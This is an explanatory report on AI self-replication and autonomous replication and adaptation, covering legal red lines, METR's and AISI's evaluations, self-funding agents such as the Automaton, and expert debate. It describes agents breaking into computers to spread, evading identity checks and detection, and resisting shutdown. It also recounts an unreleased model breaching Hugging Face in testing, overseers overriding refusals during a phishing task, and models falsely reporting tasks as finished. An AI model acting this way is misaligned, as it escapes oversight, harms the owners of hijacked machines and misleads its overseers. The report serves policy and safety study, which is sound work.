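# Resource acquisition and adaptation in dangerous AI replication

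## Copies, resources and what a legal line must do

AI self-replication occurs when an AI system creates further running copies of itself without a person carrying out the steps. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) trace the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself. Since 2023, scientists, AI companies and the drafters of European rules have all listed self-replication among serious AI risks.

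A law needs a line that a system either has or has not crossed. The obvious candidate is a legal test based on how many copies of a system run, or on whether it copies itself, but such a test could also cover ordinary services that run many copies of the same model every day and that nobody considers dangerous for it. One view therefore places the danger in an agent's ability to acquire money, computing power and accounts, keep itself running, and change its methods when they fail. Researchers call this combination of abilities autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Whether thresholds for self-funding and adaptation would give lawmakers a clearer line than a copy count depends on how these systems run, who pays for them and who can see them.

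### How one model becomes many copies

A trained language model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model. At two bytes per weight, a model with 14 billion weights takes up about 28 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. A model with 123 billion weights takes up about 246 gigabytes.

Running the model is called inference. A computer loads the weights into the memory of its chips, takes in text and calculates a continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Inference does not change the weights, so two machines with the same weights file run the same model, and each can do so independently.

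A copy here means one running instance of a model or agent, not an unused file on a disk. Providers need many copies because one loaded set of weights can serve only so many requests at once before memory runs out or replies become very slow. The number of copies needed is roughly the number of simultaneous requests divided by the number one copy can handle. If a popular service gets 2 million simultaneous requests at its peak and each copy handles 20, it needs 100,000 copies. At 4 a.m., with a tenth of the traffic, it needs 10,000. The provider's software shuts down the others and starts them again in the morning, without a person approving each start. Running fewer copies at night doesn't make the service any safer.

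An agent is a model joined to software, called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding prompts the model for a plan and a next command, runs the command, feeds the result back and repeats until the task ends. This makes the word "copy" ambiguous, because twenty agents can share one loaded set of weights, and an inspector could fairly record that as 1 copy or as 20.

An agent also may not have the weights it runs on. Many agents send requests over the internet to a model on a company's servers. If such an agent installs its scaffolding on a second computer, both installations still depend on the company and stop working when it cuts off their access. Pan and colleagues chose mainly models with downloadable weights for their experiments because only a system that can copy its own weights can make a copy that survives on its own.

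An AI agent can also hold money in a self-custody wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet controlled by whoever holds its key, which is a secret number that authorises payments. Any program can generate a key without a bank or an identity check. The agent can then receive fees and pay bills, including the bill for its own server if the hosting company takes cryptocurrency.

### Three invented cases

Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of its model to draft emails and correct code for paying customers. The company owns or rents every machine, pays all the running costs, and can stop any copy in seconds.

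Suppose an agent that has never copied itself runs on one rented server. It does small online jobs, collects the fees in a self-custody wallet and pays the hosting company each month. Its sponsor, the person who originally paid for its operation, has lost interest and abandoned it.

In the other case, an agent broke into 20 office computers, installed its weights and scaffolding on each, and started a copy on every one. The owners pay for the electricity and don't know the copies are running. If an owner wipes one computer, 19 copies remain, and any of them can look for another computer to replace it.

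A limit on the number of copies handles these cases badly. Any limit low enough to cover the 20 copies on stolen machines also covers the company, which runs many more. A limit of 1,000 covers only the company. Only a limit of zero would cover the lone agent, and that would ban AI.

A lawmaker can fix some of this by counting only the copies that a system made of itself without permission. That rule covers the 20 copies and mostly excludes the company, but it still doesn't cover the lone agent. The company isn't fully excluded because coding agents often start helper agents on the same model to split up a job, and the customer who approved the job did not approve each helper. The rule also depends on how the copies were made. If a criminal had installed the same 20 copies by hand, the software and the victims would be the same, but the rule would not apply because no system had copied itself.

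Copying still matters. Twenty independent copies are harder to switch off than one, and the agent on the stolen machines is worrying in large part because it can make more. Closing its hosting account would stop the lone agent, at least until it pays for a second server elsewhere. A test based on payment also has a gap, because it would miss the agent on the stolen machines, which pays for nothing. The broader concept of resource acquisition, meaning obtaining money, computing power, accounts or human labour by lawful or unlawful means, covers both agents.

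Experiments by Pan and colleagues show that an AI system can copy itself without supporting itself. They gave 32 AI systems ten trials each at starting a working, separate copy on another device, and found 11 of them capable of it. The success rate rose from 10% with a 14-billion-parameter model, small enough for a personal computer, to 70% with a 123-billion-parameter one. The researchers called the first step of the task "resource acquisition", but it meant getting past the login of a device the task had already made reachable. The test devices were software containers on a physical server, and no system had to earn or rent anything. A trial succeeded once the copy was running and answered queries, whether or not it could have paid to keep running.

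In further scenarios, the researchers saw some systems cope with missing software, restricted networks and too little disk space, which is a kind of adaptation. But the main result concerns copying. It means that a legal line based only on a model's ability to copy itself would have covered small downloadable models by early 2025, even though there was no evidence that any of them could support itself.

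### Five requirements for a threshold

To be effective, a legal threshold must meet five requirements. Someone must be able to observe that a system has crossed it. It must also trigger early enough for people to act, be hard to evade, exclude ordinary use, and make clear who is responsible.

The company with 100,000 copies can observe them most easily because it has logs of everything. A hosting company knows who pays for a server but often not what runs on it. The owners of the stolen machines see a slow computer. Even a developer can miss what its own model does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, during testing. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, it had underestimated what the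 model could do. It has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. This monitoring checks every token (a word or piece of a word), aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to the computing needed, but it covers only OpenAI's own systems.

Evidence available earlier is less certain. A test of what a model can do works before release, while the developer still holds the weights, but the result depends heavily on the test's design. OpenAI and Google DeepMind tested their own models on separate sub-tasks of replication and judged the risk minimal. Pan and colleagues tested the whole task from end to end, using scaffolding they built themselves, and recorded successes with models that rank well below those on public scoreboards. Waiting for an event, such as a copy appearing on a stranger's computer or a model paying its own bills for a month, gives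 firmer evidence, but that evidence comes late. For example, a threshold of 20 stolen machines is met only after the break-ins have happened.

An operator can evade a threshold based on the number of copies by dividing them among several shell companies, running one fast copy in place of ten slow ones, or altering the weights slightly and arguing that the result is a different model. If the threshold is based on money, a sponsor can, for example, secretly top up the agent's wallet so that the agent never seems to cover its own costs.

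Besides big providers, ordinary users include a programmer whose agent starts five helpers and a traveller who lets an agent buy train tickets. A carelessly drafted ban on agents that replicate would apply to the programmer, and any ban on agents that spend money would apply to the traveller.

The last requirement, that the law identify a responsible person or company, is easy to forget because red lines often begin "no AI system should", and software cannot pay a fine or appear in court. The 100,000 copies are run by an identifiable company. The lone agent may have a sponsor who has abandoned it, a host who never asked what the server was for, and a developer who published the weights years ago, and a court would need to know which of them the law means. In the case of the stolen machines, the obvious defendant is whoever released the agent, if the police can find them.

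### The wording of the main texts

In AI policy, a red line is a prohibition on something too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on an early international list of red lines, the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) in Beijing. In September 2025, two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly.

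The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (GPAI) is closer to law. Companies that sign its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), commit to specific ways of meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's own policy on when to hold a model back. The first version is OpenAI (2023), and the second is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI also wrote a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU code.

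| Text | Copying | Resources | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, 2024 | No ability to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance" | A separate line against actions to "unduly increase its power and influence" | Nothing beyond "improve itself" |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, 2025 | Example: no systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" | Nothing | Nothing beyond "improving themselves" |
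| *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, 2025 | "capabilities to self-replicate, self-improve, or modify its own implementation environment" | Access to "computational power", as a source of risk | "capabilities to adaptively learn new tasks" |
| OpenAI, 2023 framework | "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" (Critical level) | "acquire resources" (Medium level) | Such a model might "adapt to humans attempting to shut it down" (reason for the Critical level) |
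| OpenAI, 2025 framework | "survive, replicate, resist shutdown" | "acquire resources to maintain and scale its own operations" | In the category's name; "resist shutdown" implies some |
| OpenAI, governance framework | Nothing in the loss-of-control tiers | "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures" | "adaptation to hardened security defenses" (cyberattack tier) |

No passage in the table sets a number of copies. None sets a sum of money or a period of self-support either.

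The scientists in Beijing wrote their copying line about what a system is *able* to do, so a system can breach it before any copy exists. The line requires both human approval and human assistance. The systems that Pan and colleagues tested were instructed to replicate, which is arguably approval, but had no help with the work, so they would seem to breach the line. It also covers new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", so altering a copy's weights would not avoid it. The power-seeking line is about actions, and whether an action breaches it depends almost entirely on the meaning of "unduly". It is hard to argue that an agent which pays a server bill out of honest earnings has increased its power unduly. IDAIS made developers responsible for showing convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines.

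The text of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments for an international agreement by the end of 2026 but names no particular prohibition. The wording on replication comes from the organisers' answers to common questions, which add that the campaign does not focus on endorsing any specific line. Their example requires only authorisation, so a system with standing permission to copy itself would satisfy it but fail the Beijing test, which also requires human assistance. The World Economic Forum (2025) likewise gives "unauthorized self-replication" as an example of a line AI systems must not cross. The organisers also give the example of a ban on developing systems that people cannot immediately terminate after losing control of them, which may reach further than the example about copying. This ban fits the case of the stolen machines well and might also fit the lone agent, and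 applying it would not require counting anything.

The EU code's lists of risks include self-replication as one of fourteen model capabilities that signatories must consider and as one possible origin of "loss of control", meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither mention sets a threshold. The code's operative rules on copying concern model weights. Signatories must keep a secure internal registry of every device and location where they store the weights of unreleased models. If a model's involvement leads to a serious cybersecurity breach, they must report it within five days of learning of that involvement. Such breaches include "(self-)exfiltration", in which the model itself or an unauthorised person accesses the weights or transfers them out of secure storage.

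These rules do well on two of the five requirements. The 100,000 authorised copies break neither rule, and the responsible party is always the signatory. But if the agent on the stolen machines runs on weights that anyone can download, nothing has left secure storage and there is no theft of weights to report. The European Commission notes that the safety chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. That group probably excludes the makers of the smaller models that replicated in Pan and colleagues' experiments at Fudan University.

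OpenAI's 2023 framework is the only one of these texts with a word for an AI covering its own costs. It graded model autonomy in four levels and placed resource acquisition at Medium, with renting a cloud server and completing a job on the freelance site Fiverr as examples. OpenAI could still release models at Medium. It would have to stop development only if a model reached Critical and safeguards didn't bring the risk back down. A model would reach Critical if it could steal its own weights, do AI research with no human help, or "profitably" survive and replicate with minimal instruction. "Profitably" comes close to net self-funding, which means that an agent's income covers its running cost over a stated period without a sponsor's subsidy. OpenAI didn't state a period or say whose money counted.

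The 2025 version drops the word and gives the subject a lower rank. OpenAI made autonomous replication and adaptation a "Research Category", for risks that do not yet meet its criteria for close tracking, and said the threat models were not mature enough. The only response it lists is to promote the category to a tracked one. The definition is also narrow, covering survival, replication and resource acquisition only when combined with illegal activities that together cause severe harm. Elsewhere in the document, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The lone agent doing small, honest jobs falls far short of that. The definition also excludes systems that do these things by using capabilities OpenAI tracks under another heading, so an agent that hacks into office computers may belong under cybersecurity.

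OpenAI's newer governance framework no longer mentions copying in its passage on loss of control. The passage closely follows the EU code, but where the code lists self-replication among the possible causes, OpenAI lists misalignment, deception and self-improvement. Acquiring resources appears only as an example under the top tier, and only when the model does it "against active countermeasures". The lone agent would not qualify, because nobody is trying to stop it. OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except for those on self-improvement.

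Constantin reports that on 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, because the existing one no longer fits the systems the company is building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, still uses the old thresholds to class the company's Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity.

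## The 2023 study that defined autonomous replication and adaptation

Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, gave ARA its definition in December 2023. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, count a system as capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime;
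- use money or other resources to get more computing power;
- install its own weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise that a strategy is failing and switch to another.

Copying is only half of one item on this list. The words "to the extent that" make ARA a matter of degree, and the definition doesn't specify how much money a system must acquire or how long it must survive to qualify. But the system must be able to do everything on the list. A strict reading therefore excludes the agent on 20 stolen office computers if it has no way of earning money, even though it already has the computing power it needs.

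The researchers deliberately did not require a system to be able to steal its own weights or otherwise escape from its developer. They wanted a threshold that would still limit the risk after a leak or theft, when criminals can train the model further for their own purposes. If the threshold had required the ability to escape, a developer could have placed a model below it by showing that the model lacked that ability, and been wrong about the danger if someone copied the weights. The same reasoning covers downloadable models, which have nothing to escape from. The drawback is that a model can meet the definition while it is in a well-guarded data centre, doing nothing worrying.

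### Four agents and twelve tasks

Kinniment and colleagues built four agents by combining language models with scaffolding. Two used the released version of OpenAI's GPT-4, one used an earlier version of GPT-4, and one used Anthropic's Claude 1.3. All four accessed their models over the internet, so none had its own model's weights. For the task of installing a model on a rented server, the researchers instead used GPT-J, a small open model.

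The 12 tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to stealing a student's login with a fake email. The researchers meant all of them to be easier than ARA, so a system that fails most of them probably isn't capable of ARA. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a system is capable of it.

Human overseers watched the runs and stepped in mainly to intercept actions that would affect real people, sometimes playing the part of those people, to work around faults in the testing software, and to override refusals. When an agent wrote that it could not complete a task, the overseer changed the sentence to one announcing a plan, and the agent usually carried on. The study aimed to measure what agents could do, regardless of whether they were willing. The simplest agent's standing instructions even gave it the ultimate goal of controlling as many resources as possible.

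Four agents each attempted 12 tasks, for a total of 48 runs. They completed 9 runs and partly completed 3. All 9 successes came on the four easiest tasks: finding a password, making a phone call through an online service, listing the BBC's most-read articles and looking up an election figure on Wikipedia. The agents completed none of the tasks closest to the study's definition of autonomous replication and adaptation.

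| Part of the definition | Closest tasks | Result across the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Make money | Set up a Bitcoin wallet; steal a login by phishing | No completions. One agent created a wallet but could not find its credentials |
| Get computing power | Rent an Amazon server and run GPT-J on it | No completions. One agent rented the server and downloaded the code |
| Install and improve itself | Write a new agent; make the agent restart after a crash; extend how much text a model can handle | No completions |
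| Change a failing strategy | No separate task | Agents often repeated a failing step or misread the error |

The phishing run shows how these failures accumulated. A GPT-4 agent that could delegate work to sub-agents targeted a real Harvard student who had agreed to take part. It did not mention Harvard when it delegated the search for information about the student, so it studied a different person with the same name. It then wrote an email inviting the student to a university event, tailored to the wrong person's interests. Next it tried to copy Harvard's login page by writing a summary of the page and building a new one from the summary, but the result was unconvincing. To host the page, it tried to sign up with two companies under an invented email address, although it had a working one. A security check deterred it at the first company, and at the second it repeatedly clicked the wrong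 part of the page until the run ended. The attempt took more than a hundred actions. Overseers overrode refusals in ten of them, about 6%.

This agent also performed best of the four, completing four tasks. In another run, the Claude agent was supposed to make sure its scaffolding always restarted after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the agent down if the real scaffolding had been on that machine.

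The definition of ARA emphasizes resources, but the study provides little evidence about whether agents can acquire them. The researchers supplied an Amazon cloud account for the server tasks, and an email account and a debit card for the phishing, because the agents often failed to open accounts and the researchers wanted to see how they would do at the later steps. No task required an agent to earn anything. The agents failed at easier things, so the finding that they were far from capable of ARA is convincing, but the study can't show how close they were to supporting themselves.

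Kinniment and colleagues did not expect the result to last, because they had not trained the models for the tasks and had used only simple scaffolding. The released GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained further to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than the earlier version, so ordinary product training seemed to help with ARA as a side effect. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

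### The AI Security Institute's benchmark

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divided the problem differently in 2025. Its *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks in four domains: obtaining the model's weights, installing copies on new computers, obtaining money or computing power, and persistence (keeping access to those computers and staying out of human control for long periods).

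The domains in AISI's RepliBench don't match METR's 2023 definition. Its weights tasks require a model to extract a weights file from a guarded system, an ability METR had left out. It has no domain for self-improvement, and it covers adaptation mainly under persistence, where an agent has to cope with people trying to remove it. RepliBench therefore tests replication in the wild more than ARA, and a law that borrowed its domains would omit part of what METR meant by adaptation.

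AISI tested seven leading models. The best model scored over 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, or 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. AISI used pass@10, a generous measure that counts a task as passed if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10, which reaches 50% when *p* is only about 7%. Whether ten attempts are realistic depends on the task. An agent can retry a software installation many times, but a cloud company may block it after the second suspicious application.

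Scoring each stage separately also obscures how much less likely an agent is to complete all of them. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each of four stages would complete all four about 6% of the time. AISI claimed only that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate, given AISI's account of what replication requires. A regulator could use failure on these tasks to clear a model, but success would be weak grounds for declaring one dangerous.

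The models were good at tasks with well-defined interfaces. They navigated the websites of cloud companies, rented servers of the right size and handled cryptocurrency payments. They had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money. But every model failed to fool a simple know-your-customer (KYC) check, which providers use to verify a customer's identity. The task required a selfie and a matching photograph of an invented identity card. Many models tried to draw the card from scratch with a basic graphics program, and the results were crude.

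AISI concluded that models would struggle to use the ordinary financial system without a human helper. That conclusion was fair at the time, but it was based on the models' poor forgeries, and AISI expected scores to rise substantially because better image generators had come out after the test. It also doesn't apply to the lone agent from the earlier example, whose self-custody wallet requires no identity card. The effectiveness of identity checks depends on which providers have to make them.

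Some of the failures may not reflect a lack of ability. AISI saw models report a task as finished without doing anything, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or refuse to continue after noticing that the setting was simulated. METR's overseers had overridden refusals by hand. To the extent that models held back in AISI's tests, their scores understate what they could do if someone trained them not to hold back.

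In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracked results over time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models succeeded more than 60% of the time by the summer of 2025. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI had not seen any model spontaneously try to replicate. It thought success under real conditions was unlikely, because an agent would have to complete several steps in a row without being noticed. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate under those conditions.

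AISI's blog had no newer results from the benchmark by late October 2026, so the failed identity check applies to models from early 2025. AISI's other work in 2026 suggests that the old scores are now a poor guide. In March it released a test of whether agents can break out of their software containers. It also found that giving agents more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear, so a fixed limit can make a model look safer than it is.

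The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) counts copying a local file as a form of self-replication, though it ranks copying to another machine as more complex and more relevant to risk. The researchers recorded successes in 26 of 40 model-task pairings. A law that used this broad definition would cover ordinary software such as office backup programs, which also copy files. METR's definition avoids this problem because it also requires the system to be able to support itself.

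### From income to more copies

The argument that resources are the source of the danger is roughly that an agent that earns more than it spends can buy computing power and run more copies of itself. Those copies earn more money, some of which can go into improving the agents. Kinniment and colleagues asked what such a population might do with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. Even without getting smarter, it could run blackmail or ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) on a large scale, or pay people to commit crimes.

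Segerie (2024), in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, reduced the first step to whether an AI can keep earning $1 an hour if a suitable chip costs $1 an hour to rent. If it can, Segerie expected something like exponential growth, at least until the population levelled off.

Growth also depends on each copy earning more than it costs to run. Suppose each copy costs $1.00 an hour to run and earns $1.10, and starting another copy costs $50 in deposits, setup and failed attempts. A copy then needs 500 hours, or about three weeks, to pay for a second one. If nothing interferes, one copy becomes about 130,000 in a year. If a copy earns 99 cents an hour instead, it never pays for a second one and eventually runs out of money.

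Now suppose that hosting companies find and close each copy after 400 hours on average. By then it has saved only $40, and the population shrinks even though every copy makes a profit. For the population to grow, this has to hold:

(hourly income − hourly running cost) × average lifetime in hours > cost of starting a copy

Self-funding affects the first bracket. Adaptation mostly affects the lifetime, because an agent lasts longer if it can switch hosts when one closes its account. The current number of copies doesn't appear in the condition, which is a reason to look at income and adaptation instead.

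The tests provide the least evidence about whether an agent can earn money. METR didn't test this step, and AISI tested it with simulated people. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, a 2026 forum post, argues that a lone agent can't compete because any firm can start a new AI worker for less than the agent pays to keep running. For honest work this seems largely right. Competition pushes the price of a service towards the cost of the cheapest supplier, and an agent renting one server at retail prices, with no regular customers, is unlikely to be that supplier. The post says the same of crime, because it expects cartels and intelligence agencies to dominate that market too. That is less convincing, because thieves don't compete on price, and a lone agent could still find victims that others had missed.

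There is better evidence on whether models can turn money into computing power. By 2025, models in AISI's simulations could rent servers and pay in cryptocurrency. The main obstacle was proving an identity to companies that ask for one.

Pan and colleagues showed that small models could turn computing power into copies of themselves on devices within reach. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) and *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) go further and report end-to-end replication in test settings. An agent that breaks into computers can skip the earlier steps because it pays nothing to run and doesn't need a bank account, so failing AISI's identity check would not stop it. Its population grows if each copy takes over more than one new machine before someone wipes it.

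**Turning copies into better agents** is the weakest step. METR had only one task that involved improving a model, and all four agents failed it. Copies of the same weights tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them can do more work without being more capable. Rewriting the scaffolding takes little computing power and may help, but training a stronger successor takes far more than running the present model. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a forum post from 2026, proposes a route that needs less computing power than training. If agents changed their own code each time they copied themselves, the versions that spread best would become more common, as in natural selection. The agents in the experiment it discusses had fixed code, so this remains an idea about what someone might build.

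The argument is therefore strongest as a warning that agents could become hard to remove, and harmful in large numbers, without getting smarter. None of these tests provides the evidence needed to claim that a population of agents would improve itself into something much more powerful.

### The argument on LessWrong

Segerie, then at the French Center for AI Safety, argued in an Alignment Forum post on 31 May 2024 that AI safety researchers were neglecting ARA, and called for a non-proliferation treaty. Segerie thought it would probably be too late to stop an agent once it could pay for its own survival and avoid detection, because people could always download and restart the model. Segerie gave a 60% probability that ARA with full adaptation, including the ability to hide and resist shutdown, would start a gradual, irreversible loss of control.

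The critics thought this overstated the importance of an agent living at the margins of society, with people constantly trying to find it and turn it off. To remain important, a runaway agent would have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies while using a tiny fraction of their computers. If it grew large enough to spend a lot of money, it would also attract the police. Meanwhile, companies would be deploying millions of other models on purpose, some of them on sensitive work such as AI research, and any with harmful aims would already have the access that a runaway agent lacks. The critics added that ARA began as something convenient to measure, which people later mistook for a description of how a disaster would happen. The 2023 paper partly supports them. It describes harms that runaway copies could cause, but it introduces the threshold mainly as a way to put limits on risk.

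Those who defended the worry argued that runaway agents of roughly human ability could be very hard to eliminate completely. They conceded that they did not expect such agents to take even 5% of the world's AI chips or to keep pace with the big AI companies, but surviving would take much less than competing. Many chips are in private hands and nobody tracks them, and an agent with money could pay people to buy or install more. It could also split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, so that finding one would not reveal the others.

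The two sides were partly answering different questions. If a few hundred agents stayed hidden on scattered machines, law enforcement would have failed, but the critics would still consider the problem minor. The two sides disagreed more directly about whether anyone would try to track the agents down. One defender put the chance that humanity would react cautiously, by finding and shutting off every autonomous AI, at about 60%. Another worried that if governments agreed to slow AI development, agents outside anyone's control would not be bound by the agreement. The critics replied that governments capable of enforcing a worldwide slowdown could also cut off runaway agents' access to computing power.

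That reply works better against agents that rent their computers than against agents that steal them, and in 2026 the argument resumed over the ones that steal. *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here* points out that running a language model on someone else's machine uses a lot of computing power, which should expose the agent, but that the agent could work slowly and outside office hours. Critics answered that the big companies' models would find and repair the weaknesses such agents depend on. One commenter under the post gave an 80% chance that worms of this kind would appear outside the laboratory by the end of 2027, and expected them to hit the worst-protected networks first and do perhaps not much more damage than ordinary cyberattacks.

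## The Automaton, an agent that must pay for its own server

Neither METR nor AISI tested whether an agent could earn enough to pay a real bill. Conway Research's *Automaton*, open-source software released in February 2026, runs an AI agent that must pay for its own server, under the rule "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Its developer, Sigil Wen, presented it as the first AI that could earn its own living, improve itself and replicate without human help.

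### From first deposit to shutdown

To start an Automaton, a person downloads the program and enters a name, the creator's wallet address and a first instruction. The program generates a self-custody wallet on the Ethereum network. The wallet's key also serves as a login, which the agent uses to open its own account with Conway Cloud, the project's hosting service. The new wallet is empty, so somebody has to fund it. The software includes a command for this, with $5 as the example amount.

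The agent then uses Conway Cloud to buy a virtual machine (a rented share of a server), inference from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and web addresses for any sites it sets up. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep the value of a dollar. Before each step, the software shows the model its remaining credit. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the result goes into the next step. A separate background program checks the balance even while the agent is idle.

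As its balance falls, the agent passes through two states before stopping at zero. In the first, it switches to a cheaper model, wakes less often and drops inessential tasks. In the second, it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of income. The developers wrote this simple form of adaptation in advance. Its drawback is that the agent has to find new income with a weaker model than the one that failed to find any.

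An Automaton can also edit its own code while running and start child agents. For each child, the parent rents another virtual machine, sends money to a new wallet, writes a first instruction and starts the program. The child then spends from its own balance. Conway Research expects the lineages that earn money to survive and the others to die out.

### The constitution and the cloud

Each Automaton has a constitution of three ranked laws, which it passes on to its children and can't edit. The first forbids harm, deception and breaking into other systems, even when the agent would otherwise shut down. The second requires the agent to live by "honest work that others voluntarily pay for" and forbids spam and scams. The third requires the agent to be honest about what it is and does, and gives its creator full rights to audit it.

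An operator can remove these rules before the first run because the licence lets anyone change the code, even though the project's description calls them "immutable". The description mentions rate limits on self-modification, but the only spending limit it describes is the agent's balance. The creator can inspect every change, read the logs and add money, but the agent doesn't need the creator's approval to buy something or create a child.

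Conway has much more power over the agent. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, a user's post on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, compares the open code to a robot's body and the closed cloud to the system that keeps the robot alive. Requests to the language models go through Conway's server, which holds the access keys. Conway also runs the accounting, the virtual machines and the messaging between agents. An Automaton that uses a commercial model therefore has neither the model's weights nor its own account with the model's developer.

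*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. An agent at the second level covers its costs but depends on one host, so closing its account with that host stops it no matter how much money it has. A profitable Automaton on Conway Cloud would be at this level. It would still have its wallet after the account closed, and in principle it could rewrite itself to run elsewhere, but none of the operators' reports below describes an agent doing that.

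This dependence would help a regulator, since Conway can see each agent's bills and cut it off. Earnings are harder to verify because a customer's payment and a secret top-up from the creator both reach the wallet as transfers from another address, and Conway may be unable to tell them apart.

### The founder's claims and the operators' logs

In an interview summarised in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said thousands of agents were running and constantly checking for new versions of their code. Wen described buying server credits $1,000 at a time, only for the agents to use them up within minutes, and maxing out personal credit cards. If so, Wen was funding at least some of the agents' spending. Wen was vague about which agents earned anything, arguing that an agent with a profitable method would keep it quiet, as a human trader would.

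Nancy (2026) reports in *Criticized by Vitalik Buterin for veering off course, is Automaton's Web4 experiment* that the project had more than 18,000 registered agents within days of its launch on 18 February. But a registration shows only that somebody set up an agent.

One user, vmxd, did publish figures, in *An AI Agent Spent $39 and Earned $0. The Engineering Was Real*. They come from a 14-day log of a project whose slogan and features match the Automaton's, though the article doesn't name it. The agent completed 276 goals, spent $39.26 on inference and earned nothing, because nobody had asked for its work. Many of the goals were to write sales documents for customers it didn't have, with titles such as "Create live proposal batch #265". Inference cost about $2.80 a day, so one $85 job a month would have covered it.

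This gives some support to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who replied to Wen the day after the launch. According to the cryptocurrency news site ForkLog, Buterin said that putting more distance between AI systems and human feedback currently produces "slop" instead of solving useful problems.

In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, which Tiphis posted on the programmers' site dev.to, an agent calling itself Fortune Cat describes more than 230 hours on Conway Cloud. The agent had $7.61 left. The article lists "Revenue Models That Actually Work", with tips for articles first, but omits how much any of them brought in and how much money the agent started with. The $7.61 could therefore be the remains of a deposit or the profits of a business. The article ends by asking for tips, which makes the deposit more likely.

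Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, about one every 37 minutes, and all of them were dead. They were short-lived workers, so most of the deaths were probably routine, though timeouts and lack of credit were also causes, according to the account. Fortune Cat would have exceeded a legal limit of, say, 100 copies if the limit counted every child ever started, even though the agent had less than $8 and no surviving children.

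No Automaton has been shown to have covered its running costs. Some may have done so quietly, as Wen suggested. This would be fairly easy to prove, since payments to an Ethereum wallet are public, but publishing the proof might reveal how the agent earned its money.

Programmers stayed interested for at least a few months. Within days of its launch, the project had about 1,000 stars, which are bookmarks by users of the code-sharing site GitHub. About three months after the project began, SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* recorded 4,524. Stars are free to give, and they don't show how many agents were still running or who was paying for them.

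### Other agents with real bills

The most detailed evidence comes from *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a research project in Japan that gave six agents $600 each, deducted the cost of every model call, and let them look for ways to keep running. The agents ran on several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. None earned enough to sustain itself before the money ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. They also repaired failures and opened accounts for the agents, since most websites expect a human user with a phone number.

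Masumori and colleagues blame the agents' software, which wasn't yet good enough for long, self-directed work, and the internet, where there was almost nowhere an agent could earn money. They also noticed that a model that competently solves problems it is given is much weaker at finding problems worth solving for its own survival. The Automaton that wrote proposals for nobody had this difficulty.

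One of the six, sami, published its own accounts under the name samiopenlife in *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*. It earned the $50 in the second week by building one software bot for a client. After that, dev.to banned sami, a Japanese publishing site suspended it, and a job market for agents rejected every bid it made. Fortune Cat had named dev.to as its main source of income.

The spending figure looks like an estimate, because $2,370 is exactly 79 days at sami's stated budget of $30 a day. Four days earlier, samiopenlife had given the same total in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost* and had written, "I do not pay for my own existence." The researchers' numbers, $600 and then $15 a day, come to about $1,100. Even on that lower figure, the agent had earned less than 5% of its costs.

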